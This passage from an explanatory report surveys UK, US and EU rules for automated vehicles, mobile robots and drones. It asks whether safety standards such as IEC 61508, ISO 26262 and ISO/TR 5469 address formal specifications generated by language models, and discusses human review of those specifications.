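The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. It requires a statement of safety principles that aims for the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed conditions for authorisation to later regulations, and the government has said it wants the system working in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN texts to help bring automated vehicles to British roads, so the British rules may well include a safety case similar to the one in those texts. Until the regulations are final, nobody can say what they will require of a formal specification.

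In the United States, Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked for public comments on the draft UN text. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* linked the comments to the government's position on that text and to possible domestic action. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is considering topics that include safety cases and safety management systems, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. An American developer can therefore write a safety case under UL 4600, or write none, without breaking a federal rule on automated driving.

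### Mobile robots and drones

Machines that don't carry people or use public roads come under other rules. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as warehouse pallet carts. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will cover many mobile robots. Manufacturers often use IEC 61508 for control systems that have no standard of their own. None of these requires a formal specification, so a manufacturer can usually avoid questions about one by relying on tests.

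European drone rules depend on the risk of the flight. Operators need no advance permission for low-risk flights. For many riskier flights, they submit a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. The riskiest flights need certification, under rules closer to those for other aircraft. An authority that receives a proof as part of a risk assessment can question it, but has no general duty to have a formal methods expert review it.

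Research on robots in factories gives some support for keeping experts involved. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a system in which a language model proposes hazards and engineers review its work at fixed points. In a limited trial on collaborative manufacturing, the system did better than an ordinary language model and took less effort than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. The trial did not test formal specifications, but it matters for a safety case because nobody will write a requirement or specification for a hazard that is missing from the list.

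### Rules for machine-written specifications

None of these standards and laws appears to contain a rule written for specifications produced by a language model. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, knew of no provision for code written by language models in the main aviation, automotive and industrial standards, and thought such code couldn't satisfy them. One reason Ladkin gave was that IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and nobody would accept a model's output as evidence that they had all been met.

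That objection is weaker for specifications, because a company can have people review a formula and document the review themselves, as the existing rules on tools encourage. Models have improved a great deal since Ladkin wrote that in an email discussion in July 2025, but this doesn't remove the need for evidence that somebody can inspect.

Some general schemes for AI in engineering could fill part of the gap. ISO/TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that makes decisions during development from AI that only assists engineers. Under this scheme, as Validas describes it, a model would fall into the more critical group if its formulas went straight into the verifier, and into the less critical group if an engineer had to approve them first. Thomas and Wagner classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts, how much harm its mistakes could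 do, and how easily people can inspect its output. A formula is short and open to inspection, but this counts in its favour only if someone who can read it inspects it.

New standards may be more specific. Ladkin reports that experts are preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 and a new document, ISO/IEC 22440, on using neural networks in critical systems. In July 2024, ISO also marked for revision the current Part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers safety analyses (ISO, 2018).

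The Netherlands has proposed a different approach for vehicles. In October 2026, it suggested to a UN working group that manufacturers should have an "AI management system", covering data, model development, verification and changes, alongside their existing systems for safety and cybersecurity. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would regulate AI through a company's processes and avoid reapproving a vehicle after every update to its AI model. If regulators extended this approach to the AI tools engineers use, an auditor could check whether the company had a procedure for reviewing generated formulas, but would not necessarily examine the formulas themselves.
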